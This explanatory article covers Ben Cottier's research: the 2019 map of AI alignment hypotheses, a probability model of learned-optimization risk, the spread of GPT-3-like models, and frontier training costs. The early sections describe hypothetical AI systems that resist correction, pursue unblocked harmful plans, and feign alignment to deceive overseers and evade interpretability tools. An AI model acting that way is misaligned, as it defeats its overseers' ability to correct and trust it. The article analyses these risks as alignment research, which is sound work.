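# Ben Cottier on AI training costs, the spread of AI capabilities and alignment hypotheses

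## Ben Cottier's career and the 2019 map of alignment hypotheses

Ben Cottier is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on how artificial intelligence develops. Cottier has a master's degree in AI from the University of Edinburgh, worked as a software engineer, and now leads Epoch's project on AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Ben Cottier*. Cottier's profile on the forum LessWrong lists an earlier fellowship on the AI Governance & Strategy team of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Much of Cottier's published work estimates things that AI companies rarely disclose, including how long other developers needed to match OpenAI's language model GPT-3, what the largest models cost to train, and how fast data centers grow. That work began with a diagram that Cottier and Rohin Shah made in 2019 to sort out why researchers disagreed about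 the dangers of advanced AI.

Modern AI models are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, computers run the model on data and adjust those numbers step by step to improve the outputs. The final numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and modify it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Alignment concerns what a model does with its abilities. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) defines it as making an AI system dependably carry out its overseer's intentions, or at least try to. A system can try and fail, so these are different goals, and which one applies depends on the part of the paper's diagram.

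### What the diagram contains

Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the post in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). He later led a large Google DeepMind paper in the same field, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). By 2019 researchers had written many arguments for taking AI risk seriously, but Cottier and Shah thought the literature lacked an account of why someone would favour one of these arguments over another. They looked for the cruxes, meaning the hypotheses on which a person's conclusion depends.

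The map is a chart of boxes and arrows, which *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (2020), an annotated reading list, describes as a diagram linking hypotheses, scenarios, research agendas and catastrophic problems. Fifteen of the boxes contain a hypothesis phrased as a question, and the accompanying text lists related reading for each and comments on most. Some arrows are labelled Yes, No or Defer, with a line of reasoning beside them. An arrow represents a flow of evidence or a soft relation between two ideas, not logical implication. Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagreed with the reasoning next to it.

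The map relies heavily on two definitions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and it need not be an agent. "Goal-directed" behaviour is characterised by generalising to new circumstances and acquiring power and resources, but nobody had yet formalised it. This vagueness matters because several of the map's boxes depend on the second definition.

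Cottier and Shah included ideas in the map that were closely related to AI systems optimizing against humans and that someone had explained well enough for them to find plausible. They left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial among safety researchers, such as the complexity of human values and Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a measure to stop matching what it stands for once a system optimizes it hard.

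### From agents to proof, from scaling to research choices

In the box "Agentive AGI?", Cottier and Shah ask whether the first AGI will be best modelled as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent. Answering yes leads to the problem of an incorrigible superintelligence, one that resists correction by its overseers. If they blocked one harmful plan, it would turn to the nearest unblocked one, and it would have reason to deceive them until they could no longer stop it. Because such a failure would be extremely hard to foresee, people would need proof, or something close to it, that the system is aligned before switching it on. Cottier and Shah associate this line of thought most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

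A reader who answers no at the first box can turn to comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's picture of superintelligent capability spread over many specialised systems, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own across domains. The case for it rests partly on how engineers have always worked and on what AI systems looked like in 2019. Developers might still build agents because they are more efficient or easier to think about. Integrated systems might also outperform modular ones if the overhead of sharing information between modules outweighs the benefits of specialisation. An agent could even arise by accident inside something that people built for another purpose. A third answer, to defer, is for readers who think the concept of agency is too unclear to bet on. Cottier and Shah took no side, but they called for clearer notions of agency and goal-directedness.

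The box "ML scales to AGI?" concerns whether contemporary machine learning will reach general human level without fundamental changes in its assumptions or methods. The answer affects what safety researchers should work on. If machine learning does reach that level, safety techniques developed on today's systems have a good chance of applying to the dangerous ones. If a new paradigm replaces it, much of that work may be irrelevant. Proponents of the work concede this but think it is still worth doing for the chance that it will be relevant.

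Foundational research, also called "deconfusion", aims instead to understand intelligence and agency well enough to reason about systems that do not exist yet. Someone might choose it because they doubt that machine learning will scale. Someone who fully expects it to scale might also choose foundational research, if they think that alignment requires understanding even though capability does not. So answering yes at this box does not determine which research a person chooses, and anyone who holds the second view also has to defend the claim that alignment is much harder than capability or overlaps little with it.

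### Whether developers can correct course

The remaining route concerns trial and error, because a sudden jump in AI capabilities shortens the time people have to notice and fix mistakes. Cottier and Shah separated a discontinuity *to* AGI from a discontinuity *from* AGI, which they found blurred in published work. Before AGI, a jump would most likely come from an algorithmic insight, a new architecture or a large increase in resources. After AGI, the likely source is a system that improves itself. Belief in such jumps was central to the early arguments for AI risk. Cottier and Shah judged that by 2019 this belief had become considerably less common among safety researchers, largely because of the writing of Paul Christiano and Katja Grace.

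How much time developers need depends on the answer to the box "Broad basin for corrigibility?". A corrigible AI, in the sense used here, tries to help its overseer, tries to better understand what the overseer wants, and has an incentive to ensure that any subsystem it creates is aligned too. If the basin is broad, a system that developers get slightly wrong will correct itself toward the overseer's intentions, and only a large error will prevent this. Cottier and Shah wrote that this definition was still vague and that its practical feasibility was unclear. People who are optimistic about a practical approach would run experiments with tight feedback and fix errors as they appear, which assumes that no discontinuity cuts the experiments short. At the other extreme, some people want a new mathematical theory of preferences first. Readers who find a broad basin implausible would again conclude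 that developers need near proof-level assurance.

Gradual progress can also end badly on this map. Under "Creeping failure?", Cottier and Shah consider a world in which progress comes in small steps and every problem is visible, but the economic benefit of each step outweighs the problem it brings. People would come to depend on a complex system that then collapses or drifts away from their values.

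### What readers found missing

One commenter pointed out that the map covers only accidents and leaves out deliberate misuse of AI and structural risks, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. Cottier agreed that other classes of risk deserved the same treatment, but had focused on accidents out of personal interest and an impression that the literature on misuse and structural risk was too small to support such a map. Cottier was unsure of this impression, having not yet read a fair amount of the writing. The commenter agreed that there was less literature on these risks but thought a useful summary might take only a day or so.

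The same reader's more damaging objection was that the hypotheses are all technical, while correcting course also depends on whether developers will bother to do it. The commenter noted that Shah was on record as expecting AI institutions to fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter thought many at MIRI expected superficial patches instead, and an institution that bears only part of the harm from extinction may well take too little care. Cottier replied that this "seems like a real crux" and that the map should expand in that direction. The concession is important because two people could agree on every technical box leading to "correct course as we go" and still disagree about whether developers will correct course.

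Another thread concerned beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it soon may work on machine-learning safety simply because foundational theory would take too long. Cottier answered that he and his co-author had never tried to account fully for timelines, and that they had not designed the map to tell people what to work on, although it could be used that way.

Readers also questioned the diagram's arrows. One asked why "Agentive AGI?" pointed to humans being economically outcompeted rather than to a failure to load the intended goal. Cottier, writing some months later, could only reconstruct his reason, and judged the suggested link too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021 another commenter listed more missing arrows. The commenter expected scalable machine learning to lead to many powerful AIs, and comprehensive AI services to help with correcting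 course by providing better tools, but the diagram shows neither link. The comment received no reply. It shows a limit of hand-drawn charts like this one, which Cottier made in Google Drawings. A missing arrow may mean that two ideas are independent, or only that there was no room for the line.

### From a drawing to a probability model

The commenter had begun rebuilding the chart in software that could hold probabilities. By then, a team that included Cottier was doing much the same in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. The team set out in 2021 to extend the 2019 map and turn it into a quantitative model. They used Analytica, a program for decision models, and defined the arrows more strictly, so that an arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B. They also added timelines, one of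 the omissions readers had noticed. They planned to map the hypotheses first and then elicit probabilities from experts.

Cottier's list of posts includes three from the project, on learned optimization, the impact of safety research agendas, and failure modes. Cottier's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*, posted in October 2021, shows how the method breaks down a single box from the 2019 map, "Mesa-optimisation?". A mesa-optimizer is an algorithm that emerges from training and itself searches for ways to reach an objective. For example, a program might be trained to find the exit in mazes where every door, including the exit, is red. The program may learn to search efficiently for red doors, which works perfectly in training but goes wrong in a maze with a green exit.

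Cottier broke the danger into four conditions, all of which must hold. The advanced system contains a mesa-optimizer (M). Its objective matches the intended one in training but not robustly elsewhere (P). The mismatch is bad enough to make the system unsafe (U). And the people in charge fail to stop its deployment (D). Because each condition presupposes the ones before it, the probability of failure is a product:

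P(failure) = P(M) × P(P | M) × P(U | M, P) × P(D | M, P, U)

If every factor were 50%, for example, the product would be about 6%, and at 90% it would be about 66%. The post assigns no values, but it adds structure under each factor. For M, the model combines an argument about efficiency with analogies to present-day machine learning, to firms within economies and to humans under natural selection. Cottier found little debate over P, since far more objectives fit the training data than fit the designer's intention.

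The main dispute is about U, where the broad basin of corrigibility is again a reason for hope. The opposing concern is deceptive alignment, which Cottier compared to an employee on trial who works hard only to secure the job and slacks off afterwards. Almost any private goal gives a system a reason to behave this way, whereas corrigibility requires training to hit a specific target. Deception also raises D because it hides the danger from overseers, and it might exploit weaknesses in the tools researchers use to look inside a model. All of this bears on whether people can correct course.

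This clearly improves on the drawing, since a reader can now trace a disagreement to one factor. But Cottier relied mostly on a single body of work on learned optimization, did not model the alternative views explicitly, and noted that there was little empirical evidence of mesa-optimization. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents an initial software version that can take probability estimates. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), Meyer tried using AI to extract such models from written arguments, because building them by hand is laborious.

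### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since 2019 the hypothesis that machine learning scales has gained a great deal of support. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. But machine learning has not been shown to scale to AGI, the end point in the 2019 question, which by Cottier and Shah's definition requires human-level ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Epoch tried six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work and found that they could not yet automate that work. The test is small, but it fits the definition closely.

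Evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development comes mainly from two companies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot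 check much of the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a naive extrapolation from the assessment to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. The estimate is weak support for this because its lower end is close to no acceleration, although METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

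In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors. His account of his own company's work is weaker evidence than METR's outside assessment, but it supports the same conclusion.

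In their map, Cottier and Shah asked whether a single self-improving system is more likely than automation spread across many tools and teams. METR and Google DeepMind describe AI helping human staff with research, which looks more like the second, though their experience doesn't fully settle the question. A doubled pace is also some way short of the explosive growth in the map's discontinuity boxes.

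Benchmark scores and research speed don't show whether the first AGI will act as a single goal-directed agent, whether the basin of corrigibility is broad, whether alignment needs a deeper theory of intelligence, or whether overseers would recognise a catastrophic failure in time. Faster capability growth does raise the stakes of the corrigibility question, because developers get fewer rounds of trial and error and a plan to correct course depends more on systems that tolerate their makers' mistakes.

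## How GPT-3's capabilities spread to other developers, 2020 to 2022

Cottier studied how AI capabilities pass from one developer to another partly because developers are less willing to devote resources to safety when rivals are close behind them. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his series of nine posts published by Rethink Priorities in December 2022, traces how other organisations caught up with GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020. OpenAI let customers use the model through an API but kept its 175 billion weights private, so anyone who wanted the weights of such a model had to train one.

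### Definitions and method

Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and methods from one actor to others. The series covers four mechanisms. In open publication, the original developer makes something public or allows others to. Replication means training a new model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one and scoring within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. Incremental research means making a fairly small change to an existing method and producing something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two actors reach the same result independently. Nothing passes between them, but Cottier included it because it helps show how much difference a publication made. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* also mentions theft and leaks, but Cottier knew of no such case among these models and set both aside.

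A "GPT-3-like model" is a text-predicting model that is dense, meaning it uses all its weights on every input, and was trained with at least 1E+23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, since a developer can waste compute.

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted some 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. The research centers on a database of nine models studied in depth, seven of which, including GPT-3, are GPT-3-like. The other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, seem to be attempts at a GPT-3-like model that fell short. PanGu-alpha, from a Chinese collaboration of companies, universities and a state-backed laboratory, had more weights than GPT-3 but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens (fragments of text), against GPT-3's 300 billion. Cottier also surveyed the field more widely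 and, in the fourth post, counted 13 GPT-3-like models up to September 2022. Many of the figures are rough, and Cottier gave most of them with a 90% CI, a range judged 90% likely to contain the true value.

### Who caught up, and when

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Cottier's 2022 comparison with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better | Nobody outside |
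| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | Similar | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | About July 2022 | Similar | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | About August 2022 | Probably better | Applicants, on request |

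DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 with Gopher seven months after OpenAI's announcement, but it had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that work on larger models began soon after October 2019 and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3 was announced. Other models may never have been made public. One commenter guessed that Anthropic, which employed people who had built GPT-3, had matched it internally by mid-2021.

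Deliberate replication took longer. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's announcement. It scored about two percentage points lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which Cottier counted as just close enough to be a replication. Commenters objected that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than its benchmark scores suggested. Cottier conceded in a January 2023 note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3, and told the commenters that OPT-175B would probably not have counted as a successful replication if the research had started at that point.

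On that judgement, nobody in the survey had openly replicated GPT-3, so 23 months is a minimum for the time needed to do so. The estimate of roughly two years still holds if the question is instead when outsiders could first obtain the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3. The best candidate, GLM-130B, appeared after 26 months.

Another reader asked how much the results depended on the choice of GPT-3, since small companies had quickly matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival image models, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and ran on chips up to six times as efficient. Cottier's probabilities for the broader claims would move by about 20 percentage points on average if the language model cases did not generalise.

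### Why the cost fell

Cottier estimated that compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90% CI $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), about one-seventh as much. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimated totals were $49 million and $6 million. OPT-175B also had a smaller core team, with 11 people compared with 25 for GPT-3. OPT-175B was the weaker model, so its figures reflect the cost of repeating GPT-3's training method, not of matching its capabilities. Cottier estimated the cost of both runs again in a 2024 study at Epoch AI.

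Better chips explain most of the fall. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, and Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent from Google in 2022. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, compared with the V100's 125 trillion, and has 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Cottier estimated the combined gain at up to a factor of six. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, while the figure for GPT-3 was 21%. Cottier mentioned this only in reply to a reader and was unsure whether developers measure it in the same way. Published methods and free software for training large models also made the job easier.

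By then a cheaper recipe existed. In March 2022 DeepMind published scaling laws that predict a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from its number of weights N and of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens give a loss of about 2.0025. Training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, and Cottier found that the least compute that reaches the same loss is about 1.05E+23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. That compute would train a model with 15 billion weights on 1.17 trillion tokens. A developer with its own hardware could do the final training run for about $290,000. This is an estimate for a comparable model, since models with equal loss can differ in skill at a given task.

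Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) later gave a general model of how AI capabilities spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. They call this an access effect.

### Trading talent for money

A skilled team wastes less compute. Cottier expressed this with a simple formula for the compute budget B:

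B = K × Q × c × d / U

Q is the compute used in the final training run, and c is the list rental price per operation. The team pays a fraction d of that price, runs the chips at a fraction U of their theoretical speed, and uses K times the final run's compute in total. For a repeat of GPT-3's training on rented A100s, Q × c is about $0.8 million. A top laboratory might own its chips (d = 0.3), run them at half their theoretical speed (U = 0.5), and use only as much compute on preliminary work as on the final run (K = 2), for a total of about $1 million. With a 37% rental discount (d = 0.63), U at 0.3 and K at 5, the same model costs about $8.6 million.

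Cottier concluded that a $2 million budget (90% CI $0.5 million to $5 million) would be enough only for a leading laboratory to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), four people could do it if they had two years of combined experience with billion-parameter models. Cottier was 70% confident that this is roughly right, but the estimate leaves out how long a project takes and how hard it is to assemble a team. Few groups of four outside industry have $10 million to spend on compute, so most would need a sponsor.

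BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM with outside sponsorship on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. The state research agencies GENCI and CNRS provided a compute grant worth about $3.4 million. The AI company Hugging Face started the project and seems to have led the development. Chinese state-backed institutions had supported language models in a similar way. Cottier inferred that governments would rather fund a capable team than build their own. He was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model by itself.

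### The cost of running a model

Cottier used BLOOM, whose weights were available to anyone, to estimate what it takes to use such a model without its maker's help. He estimated that one rented server would generate about 150 million English words a day for $240, while the same amount of text would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. He also estimated that about 5,000 people (90% CI 100 to 45,000) had the skill to set this up. A reader who had run a similarly large model in about five hours for $10 called the 5,000 figure a serious underestimate.

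Cottier also estimated the cost of two large deployments: $160,000 to produce text equal to 1% of Twitter's output for a year, and $2 million to help a million programmers for a year. From these figures and some outside evidence, Cottier estimated that the largest worthwhile deployment would cost 20% as much as developing the model (90% CI 10% to 68%). Cottier argued that anyone hoping to limit diffusion should concentrate on development.

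In February 2023 Cottier reversed the cost claim, and now thought that companies use much more compute to deploy the most commercially successful language models than to develop them. Facebook had reported that 10% of its AI infrastructure's power capacity went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to running models. At Google, running models took about three fifths of the energy used for machine learning. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that running ChatGPT cost more each week than training it had. The Facebook and Google figures cover all kinds of machine learning and measure power or energy rather than compute, but they are consistent with Cottier's new view.

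Cottier kept the policy conclusion but changed the argument for it. A developer must pay for a whole training run before it has a product, whereas a company can start a deployment small and expand it as revenue comes in. Training therefore remains the higher barrier to entry even when deployment costs more in total.

### What slowed diffusion and what sped it up

Compute was the main obstacle. The Rethink Priorities summary estimates that the average project's total compute cost was 16 times its salary cost (90% CI 3 to 81) and 31 times the cost of collecting GPT-3's raw training data (7 to 97). Expertise was the second obstacle, and salaries understate its importance. Few people knew how to spread training over hundreds of chips and fix it when it failed, and universities struggled to hire those who did.

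EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but lacked enough chips and perhaps the necessary talent. The cloud company CoreWeave gave it free use of chips in return for testing them. The resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion weights and performed significantly worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, its main developer, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, and later put the chance that it had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident because the group had never faced the problems of a full-sized training run.

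Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers, but in Cottier's view they lacked the insight that language models would become so useful, and so predictably, as they grew larger. Cottier therefore ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up diffusion, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source tools. The GPT-3 paper itself attracted little notice. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for more than six weeks, then rose sharply in July 2020, when early API users posted examples of it writing working code.

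The open-source tools are an example of what Cottier called a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, data and methods leads to the spread of the model itself. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but NVIDIA, which sells the chips, had published a training program called Megatron-LM in 2019. The program built heavily on the design of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, and in 2021 NVIDIA explained how to extend it to thousands of chips. EleutherAI used Megatron-LM for GPT-NeoX-20B, and so did the teams behind OPT-175B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Black found it frustrating to adapt but "really fast". Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, a text collection that EleutherAI had published. Each of these contributions made it easier to build a model similar to GPT-3, although none of these developers released GPT-3 itself.

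### The effects of publishing

Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months (90% CI 1 to 18). This estimate is among the most important in the series for policy, but also among the least certain. Trends in training compute and one researcher's opinion together suggested that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early. Cottier shortened that figure, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. He could not tell whether the two companies reacted to inside information, the paper or the later excitement.

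Every developer in the nine case studies published its hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. A researcher at an AI company guessed that finding good values takes about 10% of a project's compute, and Cottier guessed 35%. Cottier gave the researcher's guess three times as much weight, which produced 16%, then halved that because developers could have borrowed settings from other published models. Cottier therefore estimated that disclosing hyperparameters saves someone replicating a GPT-3-like model about 8% of the total compute (90% CI 1% to 20%). Published training code would have helped small groups most. Cottier estimated that access to GPT-3's code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks.

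Developers also slowed diffusion by delaying publication. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

### The case for limiting diffusion

Cottier saw some benefits in diffusion, which lets groups with less money scrutinise the leading developers and supports alignment research outside their laboratories. But Cottier thought that under the publication habits of 2022, diffusion would probably speed up capabilities more than safety, because more people work on improving and applying AI than on scrutinising or aligning it. Cottier also expected AI to be better at causing harm than at preventing it. The case studies do not test these judgements.

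The seventh post, Cottier's *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance* (2022), makes the policy argument. Cottier considered compute the best input to govern because progress would continue to depend on it and it seemed the easiest to control. Other researchers had already proposed ways to govern compute, so Cottier concentrated on data and ideas. Cottier argued that developers should stop releasing large new datasets and could instead offer "structured access", which lets outsiders train models on the data without receiving a copy. Cottier also wanted developers to spend more on security and talk privately about which insights to withhold. Cottier estimated a 20% chance (90% CI 1% to 50%) that well-prepared talks of this kind would prevent the publication of one insight per year as important as DeepMind's scaling laws.

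The case studies support the proposal on insights better than the one on datasets. An insight prompted DeepMind and Google to act, whereas open code and data mostly helped EleutherAI and Meta. Withholding datasets would therefore most hinder the outsiders whose scrutiny Cottier valued. Cottier was tentative about all these proposals and recommended more study before anyone acted on them.

### Predictions

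| Cottier's forecast in December 2022 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The top three language model developers become more closed about what they publish, on average | 70% |
| Google openly publishes fewer of its best language models | 65% |
| For five years, at least one developer that can match the best results within a year wants to spread capabilities on purpose | 70% |
| Actors with fewer resources remain frustrated by their lack of access to the best models | 80% |
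| Within five years, a Western state agency gives an academic group at least $10 million to train a large language model | 10% |

Cottier also expected about 20 more actors to develop GPT-3-like models by August 2024. The fall in cost alone suggested about 100, but Cottier reduced the number because skilled people were scarce.

Cottier expected the push for openness to last at least five years, based on the forecasts about frustrated outsiders and a developer willing to release its models. After that, Cottier thought the push would more likely than not weaken substantially, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because even the open developers would judge release too dangerous. Cottier also expected the front-runners to stay more than two years ahead of most others in the ability to produce the best model of the day, but gave no separate probability for this. Epoch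 AI's later data on open models can be used to check these expectations. The forecast of a willing developer within a year of the frontier was bold in 2022, since Meta, Cottier's leading candidate, had taken about two years to produce a weaker copy of GPT-3.

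## What it costs to train a frontier model: estimates from 2023 to 2026

Cottier's first cost study at Epoch AI, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023), covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Cottier estimated the cost of each system's final training run by dividing its training compute by the number of operations that a dollar's worth of chips could deliver. This cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% CI 0.37 to 0.56), or roughly tripled. For 25 unusually large systems released since late 2015, it grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.1 to 0.4), or about 1.6x. Cottier noted that this difference in growth rates could not last long, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones.

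Cottier made the crude assumptions that every developer replaced its chips after two years and ran them at 35% of their theoretical speed, and he left out energy and networking costs. His main estimate also took chip prices from a general trend instead of using the prices of each developer's chips. A few very large early systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, made later growth in cost among the largest systems look slow. Epoch now refers readers to a 2024 study that uses prices for the actual hardware and focuses on the largest models.

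### The notable models database

Cottier, Rahman and four colleagues, from Epoch AI and Stanford University, published *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* in 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They chose their sample from Epoch's database of notable AI models. At the time, a model counted as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, had at least 1,000 citations, had at least a million monthly users, or had equivalent historical significance.

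*Acknowledgements*, by Owen and Rahman, lists Cottier among more than 30 people who collected data for the database. He also co-wrote *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2023) with six others. Epoch has since tightened its rules for including models. According to its *Inclusion* page, the citation threshold is now 5,000, though a model can also qualify if it cost more than $1 million to train.

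The cost study started with 796 notable models. Of these, 276 had a training compute estimate and a release date between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and 41 were frontier models, meaning they were among the ten models with the most training compute when they were released. The sample depends on what companies disclose, because a model without a compute estimate cannot be included.

### Two ways to price a training run

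Developers can use their chips again after a training run, so the whole purchase price overstates what the run cost. Cottier and colleagues therefore charged each run for the value its hardware lost during training. They assumed that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which new chips were improving in performance per dollar. The calculation has two steps:

Value per chip at the start = acquisition cost per chip / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

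Amortized cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10, about 0.32, is the fraction of its value that a chip loses in a year under this linear approximation. The exact fraction is 0.28, but the approximation needs only total chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more often than the number of chips or the length of the run. The authors then add the cost of electricity.

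For the open model BLOOM-176B, the calculation starts with the price of an NVIDIA A100 chip, about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives an acquisition cost of about $30,600 per chip. BLOOM's training began about 1.6 years after the A100 became available, when each chip's share of the cluster was worth about $18,300. Training took 1,161,261 chip-hours, or about 133 chip-years. Multiplying $18,300 by 133 and by 0.32 gives about $0.78 million before energy, close to the paper's $0.8 million.

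The cloud-price method is much simpler:

Cloud-price cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

For BLOOM, this method gives $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per chip-hour, compared with $0.67 under the first method. The actual cost was probably between the two estimates. BLOOM's grant of about €3 million covered the whole project, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. From these figures, Cottier and colleagues inferred that the run cost about $1.2 million, which is somewhat nearer to the amortized estimate.

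### What the frontier models cost

| Measure | Growth per year (90% CI) | Models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4x (2.0 to 2.9) | 41 | $40 million |
| The same, without Google's chips | 3.0x (2.4 to 3.7) | 22 | – |
| Cloud price | 2.5x (2.1 to 3.1) | 36 | – |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5x (2.1 to 3.0) | 40 | $800 million |

The cost of a frontier training run grows 2.4x a year, doubling about every nine months. GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced model in the study, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times as much as the run itself, because the run used up only a small part of the hardware's value. The purchase price is the better measure of what a newcomer would have had to raise if it could not rent hardware.

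Google's TPU chips make the cost estimates much less certain because Google has never sold them. Cottier and his co-authors made a low estimate of each chip's price from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of comparable NVIDIA chips. For the TPU v4, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and the team used their geometric mean, about $5,200. If models trained on TPUs are excluded, costs grow faster and the trend line fits the data better.

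The estimated growth rate is more robust than the cost estimate for any single model. It hardly changed with different depreciation rates, or when the frontier was defined as the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10. Individual estimates for models trained on GPUs have a 90% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 4 times the stated value. For GPT-4, that is $12 million to $160 million.

Only two models had reported costs that could be used to check the method: BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B. The training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low. The amortized method, which the paper prefers, did better on BLOOM but much worse on OPT-175B. Both models cost far less to train than GPT-4, so they are a weak test of estimates for frontier models.

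### Staff and experiments

Cottier and his co-authors also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of researchers and engineers. They assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. They had little evidence for this range. OPT-175B's developers had put the total at roughly twice the final run, and BLOOM's smaller versions had used about 63% of that project's compute.

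To estimate staff costs, Cottier and his co-authors counted the contributors named on each model's paper, guessed how much of their time each had given, and multiplied by typical pay. The median was $330,000 a year, including equity. Staff made up 29–49% of development costs, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest proportion of staff costs, but its paper names 941 contributors, and the co-authors suspected they had overestimated how much work many of these people did.

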